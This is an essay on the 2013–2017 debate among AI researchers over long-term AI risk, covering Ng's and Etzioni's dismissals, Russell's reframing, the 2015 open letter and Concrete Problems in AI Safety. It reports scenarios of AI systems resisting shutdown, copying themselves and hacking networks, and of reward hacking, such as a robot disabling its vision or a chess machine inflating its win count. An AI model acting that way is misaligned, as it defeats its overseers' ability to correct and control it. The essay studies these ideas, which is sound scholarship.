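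Published remarks from the same years show people setting different standards for who counted as an expert. Schmidt wanted a computer scientist, and Naam wanted an AI researcher. Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology", which would exclude many professors. Russell met Schmidt's and Naam's standards. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, met Ng's, and he had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company to Google. But these standards came from different speakers, and none of them is on record as changing his standard after somebody had met it. Krueger's story is the only evidence here of that happening, so the case that researchers redefined expertise to keep the subject out is suggestive at best.

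There is better evidence of a tension in how AI researchers describe their work, as both a bold project and sober engineering. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype harmed their research because it led people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate a little to convince investors and secure funds. Gieryn's theory predicts this combination. The specialists were talking about hype in general, so their admission does not show that any of them privately believed in the risk.

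### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng also made the most quoted dismissal of the period. In February 2015 he told the interviewer for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that people might settle the planet in a few hundred years and overpopulation might then become a pressing problem, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. According to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he added that he did not object to people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". He had previously served on one such committee, the AAAI panel of 2008–2009.

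Ng had technical grounds for thinking that human-level AI was distant. He pointed out that English-Chinese translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human learning works very differently and that AI would need significantly different algorithms to match it. That was a reasonable inference from the systems of 2015, but it did not establish when human-level AI would arrive, and Ng did not claim that it did. When the interviewer asked about sentient AI in forty years' time, he talked about algorithms, and he later said that AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or thousands, "I don't know".

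Ng's remark makes two claims, that the danger is far off and that early work on it is useless. Replies have mostly addressed the first. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) called for more research on the risk, even though it predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect. It favored starting early because the safety work itself would take several decades. If that work takes thirty years, it can safely begin in ten years if the machines are forty years away, or in seventy if they are a century away. The right time to start therefore depends on both the arrival date and the length of the work. Ng discussed only the arrival date, and he was so unsure of it that he could hardly rule out an early one.

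Russell objected to the comparison itself. In a passage reproduced in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), he pointed out that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas governments and companies already devote huge resources to making AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

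The claim that early work is useless is harder to answer. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, made it well in a 2015 interview. He was content for people to raise awareness and scope out possibilities, but he compared designing specific safety mechanisms to trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Engineers cannot test a safety device on a machine whose workings they do not know, and they may spend years on the wrong design. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that the AI safety community has produced a large number of publications, but a field can publish a lot without making progress. A better reply would have been to find problems that researchers could already study in existing systems and that would probably persist in later ones. Littman's objection was a good reason in 2015 to doubt detailed plans for controlling a superintelligence. It was a weaker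 reason to leave the whole subject alone, and he did not say that people should.

Some of the timing argument's appeal probably came from the field's history. *Facing AI extinction*, an AI researcher's 2023 essay in *New Scientist*, attributes the lack of concern mainly to culture and history. After several rounds of hype, it argues, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as driving a car. The researcher had known the arguments about power-seeking machines before 2012 and had assumed that AI researchers must have good reasons for not worrying, but ten years in the field changed that view. The essay is an insider's opinion about colleagues' motives, from someone who had come to fear the risk, but it fits what the AAAI panel wrote about slow and disappointing progress.

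### Science fiction and the off switch

In March 2016 Schmidt told an audience at Columbia University that fears of computers running amok were the stuff of movies, according to Roberts (2016) in *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*. Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". The first major report of the Stanford study that had grown out of the AAAI panel, published in 2016, also included a reassurance that began "Unlike in the movies", as Russell noted in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*.

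Films explain why the idea comes so easily to mind, which is a reason to be suspicious of the fear, but they have no bearing on whether the idea is true. The comparison with films also tended to replace Bostrom's argument with a different one. Ng said he saw no path for software "to turn evil", and that few people he talked to thought AI was on the way to sentience or consciousness. The argument for long-term risk needs neither malice nor consciousness. The two writers for the World Economic Forum said so explicitly in 2014, when they described the destruction of humanity as a possible side effect of what a machine was doing. People who had read only the newspapers may have missed this, and Musk added to the confusion by talking of "summoning the demon".

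Etzioni made a more careful objection in the passage that Naam quoted, where he said that the popular dystopian vision was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program plays better than any person, but it doesn't decide for itself to do anything else. He was right that the two are different, and a very capable system that only answered questions would be less dangerous than one that acted. But people have good commercial reasons to give a capable machine an objective and let it act, and the argument for long-term risk requires only that, not a machine that invents its own goals.

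A more serious version of the fiction charge is that claims about superintelligence are untestable. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) connects existential-risk scenarios with what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann called "speculative ethics". Nordmann complained that writers on new technology begin with an "if" and then discuss the consequences as though it had already come true. This happens in writing about superintelligence, where one uncertain assumption often supports the next. That is a good reason to keep asking how likely each step is, but it does not justify treating a scenario's probability as zero, because the denial of an untestable claim about the future is also untestable.

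Huw Price, a philosopher who had helped to run a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the uncertainty counts against the people who dismiss the risk. He proposes that the greater the possible damage, the less likely a failure has to be before anyone may ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a Space Shuttle, while engineers put the actual chance at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk when the whole species is at stake. By this standard, the AAAI panel's word "unlikely" was not enough to dismiss the risk, because it could also describe a one per cent chance, which is far above that limit.

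Under Price's rule, anyone can meet a low enough bar by describing a large enough disaster, so the rule needs a way to distinguish AI from every other imaginable catastrophe. Price proposes listening to experts, and he points to Russell and other leading scientists. That makes credentials important again, which helps explain why it mattered so much whether researchers of Russell's standing were counted as experts.

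In a further argument, Schmidt asked at the Stockholm conference whether people wouldn't notice that computers were trying to destroy them and start turning them off. He imagined the AI moving from machine to machine in a race to the last computer, and said, "It's a movie." Swoboda and colleagues treat this as an instance of what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, people can stop a superintelligence from threatening humanity because they could intervene at each step that would have to come first: building it, handing over the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to weapons and failing to switch it off.

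Swoboda and colleagues think that only the first of these points offers much hope. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it could earn money, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument is effective against somebody who accepts that such a machine exists, but partly because any safeguard will fail against a machine defined as better than people at nearly everything. Schmidt could reply that abilities would improve gradually and that people would notice trouble while they could still handle it. His argument would then depend on developers recognising a dangerous system and agreeing not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would do either. AI models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month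 pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

The same Business Insider article mentioned that DeepMind, a laboratory at Schmidt's own company, Google, had worked on an off switch, a "big red button" to keep people in control of AI. Schmidt soon softened his position. In a 2016 article with Sebastian Thrun, another member of the AAAI panel, he still wrote of a "hypothetical dystopia", but Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt says AI doomsday scenarios 'worth thoughtful consideration'* reports that the two thought the scenarios deserved some consideration. In 2023 he called AI an existential risk, chiefly because of malicious use, and Fortune (2024) reported his fears about AI that improves itself.

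### The charge of distraction

One objection to long-term risk concerns was that they got too much attention, even if they were true. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that many prominent researchers saw Bostrom's views as a distraction from AI's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. Ng thought employment deserved attention. In March 2016 he predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, and he suggested a basic income or paying people to study. According to Stanford's *Andrew Ng*, he later said that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash this sort of problem. AI ethics researchers later developed this criticism much further.

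The charge could well be true, because time, money and newspaper space are limited, but it needs evidence that talk about long-term risk reduced work on something else. Swoboda and colleagues looked for such evidence in the charge's later form, the Distraction Argument, which says that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and turns politicians towards future dangers, all at the expense of present harms. They found little support for it. Investment had soared, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. An analysis of search trends and funding by the blogger Erich Grunewald suggested that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown.

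The paper allows that there may be some distraction, since a measure against one kind of harm can be useless against another. Its evidence also comes almost entirely from 2023 and 2024, when AI was in the news every day and attention was plentiful, so it cannot show what happened in 2015. One of its seven authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk. The safest conclusion is that researchers asserted the distraction in 2014–2016 without anyone demonstrating it, and that it has not been ruled out for those years either.

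Another argument for concentrating on present problems is the Argument from Human Frailty, as Swoboda and colleagues call it. According to this argument, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious. Since there are already good reasons to guard against these failings, nobody needs to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved better. But if "frailty" covers every mistake that could lead to a catastrophe, the argument amounts only to the claim that people should avoid mistakes. Someone would still have to study scenarios about superintelligence to find out which mistakes matter most.

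### Etzioni's survey of the AAAI fellows

Etzioni brought several of these arguments together in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. He objected that Bostrom's only substantial data on timing came from four surveys of doubtful quality. The respondents included participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. Bostrom's combined results gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Etzioni wanted to hear from more distinguished people, so he chose the fellows of AAAI, whom the society elects for significant and sustained contributions to the field.

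In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 fellows on Etzioni's behalf, and 80 replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. Its one question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the percentages, and the numbers of people are calculated from them.

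| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and wrote that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for 92.5 per cent of respondents. The article's subtitle made the stronger claim that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

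Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly objected that Etzioni had drawn conclusions about whether superintelligence was dangerous from a question about when it would arrive. He had not asked the fellows about danger. Russell was one of the 54 who chose "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's headline counted one of the best-known people warning about the risk among the experts who were not worried. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most experts expected them to be more than 25 years away.

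They also denied that the survey contradicted Bostrom. More than half of Bostrom's own respondents had put a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, and superintelligence would presumably come later. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough, and he thought that the surveys he cited gave too little weight to late dates. One of those surveys had also asked the most-cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effects would be bad on balance or catastrophic. Because that figure combines bad and catastrophic outcomes, it doesn't show that most of them feared extinction, but the question was at least about harm.

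Another weakness of Etzioni's question was that it asked for a single answer rather than probabilities. A fellow who saw a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would naturally have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would one who saw no chance before 2500. One respondent commented that it would most likely take centuries, but the survey could not show how many others agreed.

The 20 fellows who answered "never" were in effect claiming that superintelligent AI is impossible. Russell has called this claim surprising from AI researchers, since the field's founders set out to build machines as intelligent as people. Boundary-work could explain these answers, if researchers give up the field's largest ambition when asked about its dangers. But no one had asked these fellows the same question before the warnings became famous, so they may always have held this view.

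The survey did usefully correct headlines implying that superintelligence was close, since few of the fellows who replied expected it by about 2040. Etzioni also acknowledged that surveys depend heavily on wording and selection, and he listed the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI. He closed by complaining that predictions of doom often ignored AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that an engineer who studies meltdowns is not overlooking the value of cheap electricity. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of atomic energy "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong to say never, but AI also has examples of the opposite mistake, such as Simon's forecasts, and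 neither kind helps much in predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

In November 2016 Etzioni apologised for printing a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump in his article. The comparison came from an anonymous fellow he had quoted, who also called Bostrom a "professional scare monger". On the substance, Etzioni wrote that "time will tell".

As Krueger remembers it, open mockery was becoming less common by then. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he said he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and then describe their own work on computer vision.

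## How established AI researchers vouched for the subject, 2013–2017

While Ng and Etzioni were dismissing long-term risk, other senior AI researchers began to say publicly that it deserved study. A doctoral student who works on something colleagues regard as science fiction may struggle to find a job, but a famous professor with a permanent post risks little beyond some teasing. Once the professor has spoken, the student can cite a respected member of the field instead of a web forum. The professor also knows which words put colleagues off, and can restate the worry in terms most of them will endorse.

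This kind of vouching relies on the speaker's reputation as well as on the argument. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued Stuart Russell's later book on the problem, *Human Compatible* (2019), partly "as an artifact", because it proved that top scientists took AI safety seriously. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served that purpose before, but Bostrom was a philosopher.

### Russell's version of the argument

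The first edition of Russell's textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?", long before the question was in the news. He explained later in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that people in AI had not seemed to be thinking about success very much, probably because it was too far away. In 2013 he suggested to a lay audience at a London art gallery that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in humanity's future.

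In April 2014 Russell and three physicists, Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published an article for the general public. The Independent ran it in Britain on 1 May under a headline that named Hawking and the Hollywood film *Transcendence* but not Russell. The four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. In the short term, they wrote, AI's impact depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on this outside four non-profit institutes, which included Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. The article only partly succeeded in vouching for the subject, because Hawking's fame overshadowed Russell, the only AI researcher among the four, and critics such as Schmidt could still object that Hawking was not a computer scientist.

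Russell also made the case to his own colleagues. In late 2014, Russell wrote that nobody had to prove that AI would end the world, because a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough, according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Price had helped to run. He conceded that many of the usual arguments were unconvincing and recommended Omohundro's more substantial ones, which the 2009 panel's report had left out. In an essay for Edge, a website where scientists debate large questions, he summarized the main point as "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

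This version of the argument began from the way AI researchers already defined their work, and didn't depend on robots turning evil or suddenly becoming conscious. Russell (2017) pointed out in *Provably Beneficial AI* that AI, like economics, statistics and control theory, assumes that somebody else supplies the objective and that the researcher's task is to achieve it as well as possible. If the objective is wrong, better AI achieves the wrong thing more thoroughly. Researchers who accepted the textbook account of AI could hardly dismiss this argument as unscientific.

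The partial remedy that Russell proposed, inverse reinforcement learning, was also familiar. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program works out which behaviour earns it the most reward, whereas in the inverse form it observes somebody's behaviour and works out what that person is trying to achieve. A household robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind coffee beans and then look happy should learn that the owner values coffee in the morning. Russell had published on the method in 1998 and developed it further in a 2000 paper with Andrew Ng, who later made the Mars comparison.

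Russell wanted safety to be more than a new research topic. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, the slides for a talk in January 2015, he wrote that the problem should be an intrinsic part of AI, "just as containment is a part of fusion research", and that the field might need to change the way it defines itself. Two years later he observed that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without needing to add that they don't fall down. This was boundary-work in the opposite direction to the 2009 panel's, because Russell was redescribing AI to include safety. He also wrote, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!", which separated the subject from ethics and so made it easier for engineers to accept.

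### What Selman reported in Puerto Rico

Russell gave the January 2015 talk in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, whose president was Tegmark. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the organising committee, including Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, the three founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired AAAI's 2009 panel. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Vinge and Wallach also attended. The 2009 panel had reviewed their concerns without including them, and Wallach had complained about its membership.

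The field had some outside help in turning to the subject. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who worried about existential risk, helped pay for the meeting, along with the institute and the Cambridge centre. Only one of the main sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was mostly about superintelligence, while others dealt with jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. The organisers kept journalists out and let nobody share a participant's statements without permission. That made it easier to speak candidly, but it also means the main record of what people argued is the slides some speakers released.

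Selman spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk. His slides are especially valuable because he had co-chaired the panel that proposed to reassure the public. He recalled that in 2009 the outsiders' warnings had seemed alarmist and the general sentiment had favoured careful study but not urgent action. Five years later, he reported, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", and progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

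Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. AI researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning that assumed the program would be given a description of its surroundings, but robots could not really see or hear. Selman said that even Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race for Thrun's team, drove around "blind". Once machines could recognise objects and speech, engineers could connect these abilities to the earlier methods. Selman also mentioned commercial investment on a scale new to the field, and deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed vastly more data and computing power. He noted that researchers had not predicted its success and that many had moved away from neural networks.

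This is roughly what one would expect if AI researchers were responding to evidence. The panel had felt comfortable because progress was slow, and its co-chair, Selman, reported less comfort when progress sped up. But advances in machine perception, like the slow progress before them, are mainly evidence about when advanced AI might arrive. Omohundro's argument was as strong in 2009 as in 2015, and Selman did not mention anyone finding a fault in it. Selman's "good fraction" was also only an impression, and many in the audience he shared it with were already worried.

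Selman saw "no consensus on what should be done". The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, he thought, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, because driverless cars and trading systems also depend on it. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them. One slide called this "Friendly AI by design (Russell)". Yudkowsky had been writing about "friendly AI" since about 2001. Russell had his own design proposal, so the credit was fair, but the phrase had evidently become easier to use once it was associated with a Berkeley professor.

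### The open letter and its attachment

On 11 January 2015, six days after the conference, the institute released an open letter that Russell had drafted. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 initial signatories, and over 11,000 people eventually signed. The list began with Russell, Tom Dietterich (then president of AAAI), Horvitz and Selman. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, also signed, as did Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Etzioni.

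The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is only a few paragraphs long and very mild. It contains the word "pitfalls" but not "risk" or "superintelligence", and "control" appears only in "control theory". The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and that its impact on society would probably grow. They recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and said some of it could begin at once. They did not state how bad, how likely or how soon the pitfalls might be, so people who feared human extinction and people who worried only about faulty driverless cars could both sign.

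The attached document was more specific. It later appeared as an article under the same title, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) began with short-term questions about employment, legal liability, autonomous weapons and privacy. (Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.) They then divided the computer science into four parts:

- **Verification** means proving that a system satisfies a formal specification.
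- **Validity** means making sure that a system which satisfies its specification does not still behave badly.
- **Security** means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means keeping people able to correct the system after it starts to operate.

Their example of a validity problem was a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do this best by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again and again.

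The second half of the document covers long-term research under the same four headings, and so presents a superintelligence with the wrong goal as a later and more serious case of the problem with the vacuum cleaner. Under "control", the three took up Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources and recommended work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction. The intelligence explosion is the last topic before the conclusion.

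"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that long-term work was worthwhile if there was a "non-negligible" chance that researchers would succeed in building broadly human-level systems in the foreseeable future, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. This is a good argument for doing some research, and it holds without settling the dispute about when such systems will arrive. But one reader might take "non-negligible" to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance and another might take it to mean an even chance, and those readers should support very different amounts of work. The comparison with insurance supports only what the paper called a "modest investment".

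Russell and colleagues also wrote that people had signed the letter "in support of the research priorities outlined here". The letter's wording doesn't quite support that claim. Signatories endorsed more research on robust and beneficial AI, and the letter cited the document as a source of examples, so a person could honestly sign it while thinking the research in the document's second half was not worth pursuing.

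The 2015 open letter and the accompanying paper, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", both presented the 2009 AAAI panel as a forerunner. "Research Priorities" described itself as a "natural continuation" of such efforts. This was partly true, since the panel had recommended further research, and the paper quoted those recommendations. It also quoted the panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", followed by an ellipsis. Among the words omitted were the panel's doubts about loss of control, although the quotation appeared in a section about control. The paper also left out the panel's advice to reassure the public. The omissions were not necessarily meant to mislead, and the panel's co-chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had both commented on a draft. But an AAAI precedent was useful to people seeking the field's approval,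 and shortening the quotation made the panel look like a better precedent.

Russell's own view remained much stronger than the letter's. In May 2015 he gave a public lecture in Cambridge, where CSER had announced he would argue that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required". The letter recommended "expanded research", which people could support without reorienting the field. That December, AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed the letter under the heading *Letter to the Editor*, so the subject now appeared in an official publication of the society that had once played it down.

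### Signatories who expected little danger

The letter left room for disagreement among its signatories. On 26 January 2015, fifteen days after its release, its second and third signatories responded in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) to the "luminaries" who had spoken of a threat to humanity. Users of a web forum disagreed about what the two meant. In a thread now titled *misleading title removed*, one user quoted their remark that "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction", and another objected that both had signed the letter. The letter's wording allowed them to sign it and still hold that view.

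Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, that October in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society. They still attributed the fear of extinction to prominent people "mostly from outside of computer science". They thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits of algorithms for learning and reasoning, but admitted that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work. They judged the risk of losing control "to be very small and far in the future", but still wanted computer scientists to study it and to develop safety practices if it proved significant.

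Dietterich and Horvitz urged colleagues to concentrate on nearer problems: software bugs, cyberattacks, badly worded instructions, confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They named the problem of bad instructions after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. Their example was a self-driving car that is told to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" and drives at 125 miles an hour. They wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence were variations on this theme. They thus accepted that machines can pursue badly stated objectives, a central step in the argument for long-term risk, but rejected the expectation that machines would soon be capable enough to make such a mistake catastrophic. Their article treated part of the subject as a respectable technical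 problem while ranking the danger from superintelligence well below ordinary software failures.

Horvitz had already planned a long-term study of such questions. He proposed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence to Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted it that June, half a year before the Puerto Rico conference. Its endowment is meant to support a new panel every five years for as long as Stanford exists. In his memo on the study's topics, Horvitz included loss of control, but he also proposed, under psychology, studying the basis for fears about superintelligence and how popular media contribute to them.

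In September 2016, the first panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and contrasted this with "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. Four of the 17 members, including Etzioni, had signed the open letter. The finding was sound within its scope, but the panel's brief was to consider a typical North American city over the next fifteen years, so it could say little about machines that might arrive later. In a news report reposted by the website Gotcha!, Russell agreed that the threat was not imminent but questioned whether the panel was too optimistic. Tegmark thought the panel had dismissed unforeseen advances too hastily.

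Horvitz presented the report in December 2016 with a short history that began with the 2009 panel. The panel's own report had described overall scepticism, but Horvitz now listed "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence". Given McAllester's dissent, Horvitz's summary is the more accurate one, though it came seven years late, after the scepticism had become less convenient to recall.

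### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected views from earlier reports on AI and tried to distil them into principles for the participants to discuss. The discussions were often contentious, according to Gizmodo, and the organisers kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of attendees agreed with it. They kept twenty-three, divided into sections on research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues.

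The longer-term section was bolder than the 2015 letter. It named "catastrophic or existential risks" and called for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve themselves. But it asked for efforts against such risks "commensurate with their expected impact", meaning roughly the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Anyone who thought the probability was close to zero could accept this principle and do almost nothing. Another principle advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because there was "no consensus" on them. The 90 per cent rule ensured that every principle that passed had wide support among those attending, but the organisers had chosen whom to invite, and the rule also favoured wording that people could accept for different reasons.

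A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers covered the problem as Russell had described it, and gives some idea of how far his argument had spread beyond such meetings. According to AI Impacts, two thirds of them considered the problem at least moderately important, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field.

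## How long-term worries were rewritten as machine learning problems

Littman had compared designing safety mechanisms for superintelligence to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley avoided this objection by looking for the same kinds of failure in existing machines. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), described five problems that they thought were ready for experiments. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with helping to set the field's early technical agenda.

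To turn a long-term worry into a machine learning problem, a researcher starts with a claim about a future superintelligence, for example that it would ruin the world because its makers gave it a badly stated goal. The researcher then sets aside the machine's extreme abilities and looks for a present-day program with a badly stated goal. Finally, the researcher chooses a way to measure the failure, such as counting how often the program gets a high score without doing its task. A doctoral student can work on that problem and a reviewer can judge the results without needing an opinion about superintelligence.

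### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues called their subject "accidents", meaning cases where a designer has some task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They said accidents can happen in almost any engineering discipline, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
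|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Switches off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot check the work often enough | Throws away a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
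| Safe exploration | Trial and error does damage | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses factory cleaning methods in an office |

Side effects and reward hacking occur when the designer has specified the wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns cases where the designer can recognise good work but lacks the resources to inspect it often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but problems arise from how the system learns or the data it learned from.

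Side effects are one example of a philosophical worry that became a mathematical problem. Bostrom and others had warned that a machine would be indifferent to everything its goal left out. Amodei and colleagues asked what penalty would stop an agent (a program that acts in an environment) from disturbing things unnecessarily. The simplest penalty is the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the environment's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. But an agent with this penalty would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the future under the agent's actions with the future if the agent did nothing. Even that can fail, because a robot carrying a heavy box may drop it if it suddenly does nothing. For a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested a simple simulated world in which an agent pushes a block past vases whose positions change each time.

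"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with extreme scenarios in a few sentences. It cited Bostrom's book and acknowledged that much of the public discussion had been about superintelligent agents with the wrong objectives. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had given half of their research priorities to the long term, including the intelligence explosion. "Concrete Problems" left that half out, so someone who found machine takeover absurd could agree with nearly everything in it. Amodei and colleagues still believed their work would probably help against both short-term and long-term risks.

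### The first workshops

Conferences let researchers organise workshops on new subjects before the main programme has room for them. AAAI held one on AI and ethics in January 2015, where Yudkowsky and three co-authors presented "Corrigibility", about machines that do not resist correction. An early machine learning workshop on these concerns was "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", held at the International Conference on Machine Learning in New York in the same week that Amodei and colleagues released their paper. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's six co-authors, helped organise it. The workshop's title referred to systems that work in the laboratory but fail elsewhere, a problem known as distributional shift.

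Later titles were less cautious. NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, then called NIPS, held a workshop on "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in December 2017. The International Conference on Learning Representations held one on "Safe Machine Learning" in 2019, and NeurIPS held an "ML Safety Workshop" in 2022.

A workshop is modest evidence of acceptance, since a large conference runs dozens of them and its reviewers do not vouch for each workshop paper. But these workshops pass Star's stricter test for a boundary object, because people with different worries did some work together at them. A researcher who wanted medical software to cope with a new hospital's scanners could submit a paper to the same workshop as one who feared superintelligence, and they could review each other's papers.

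### Reward hacking, from a chess machine to swarms of agents

Badly specified goals are the best example of this rewording, because researchers have worked on them at every stage. In a 2008 paper, Omohundro predicted that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. He also considered whether a machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible might cheat by raising its count of wins instead of playing. He thought a sufficiently capable machine would refuse to, because it would understand that a higher count is not a won game. On this view, the danger came from a machine that actually pursued its goal.

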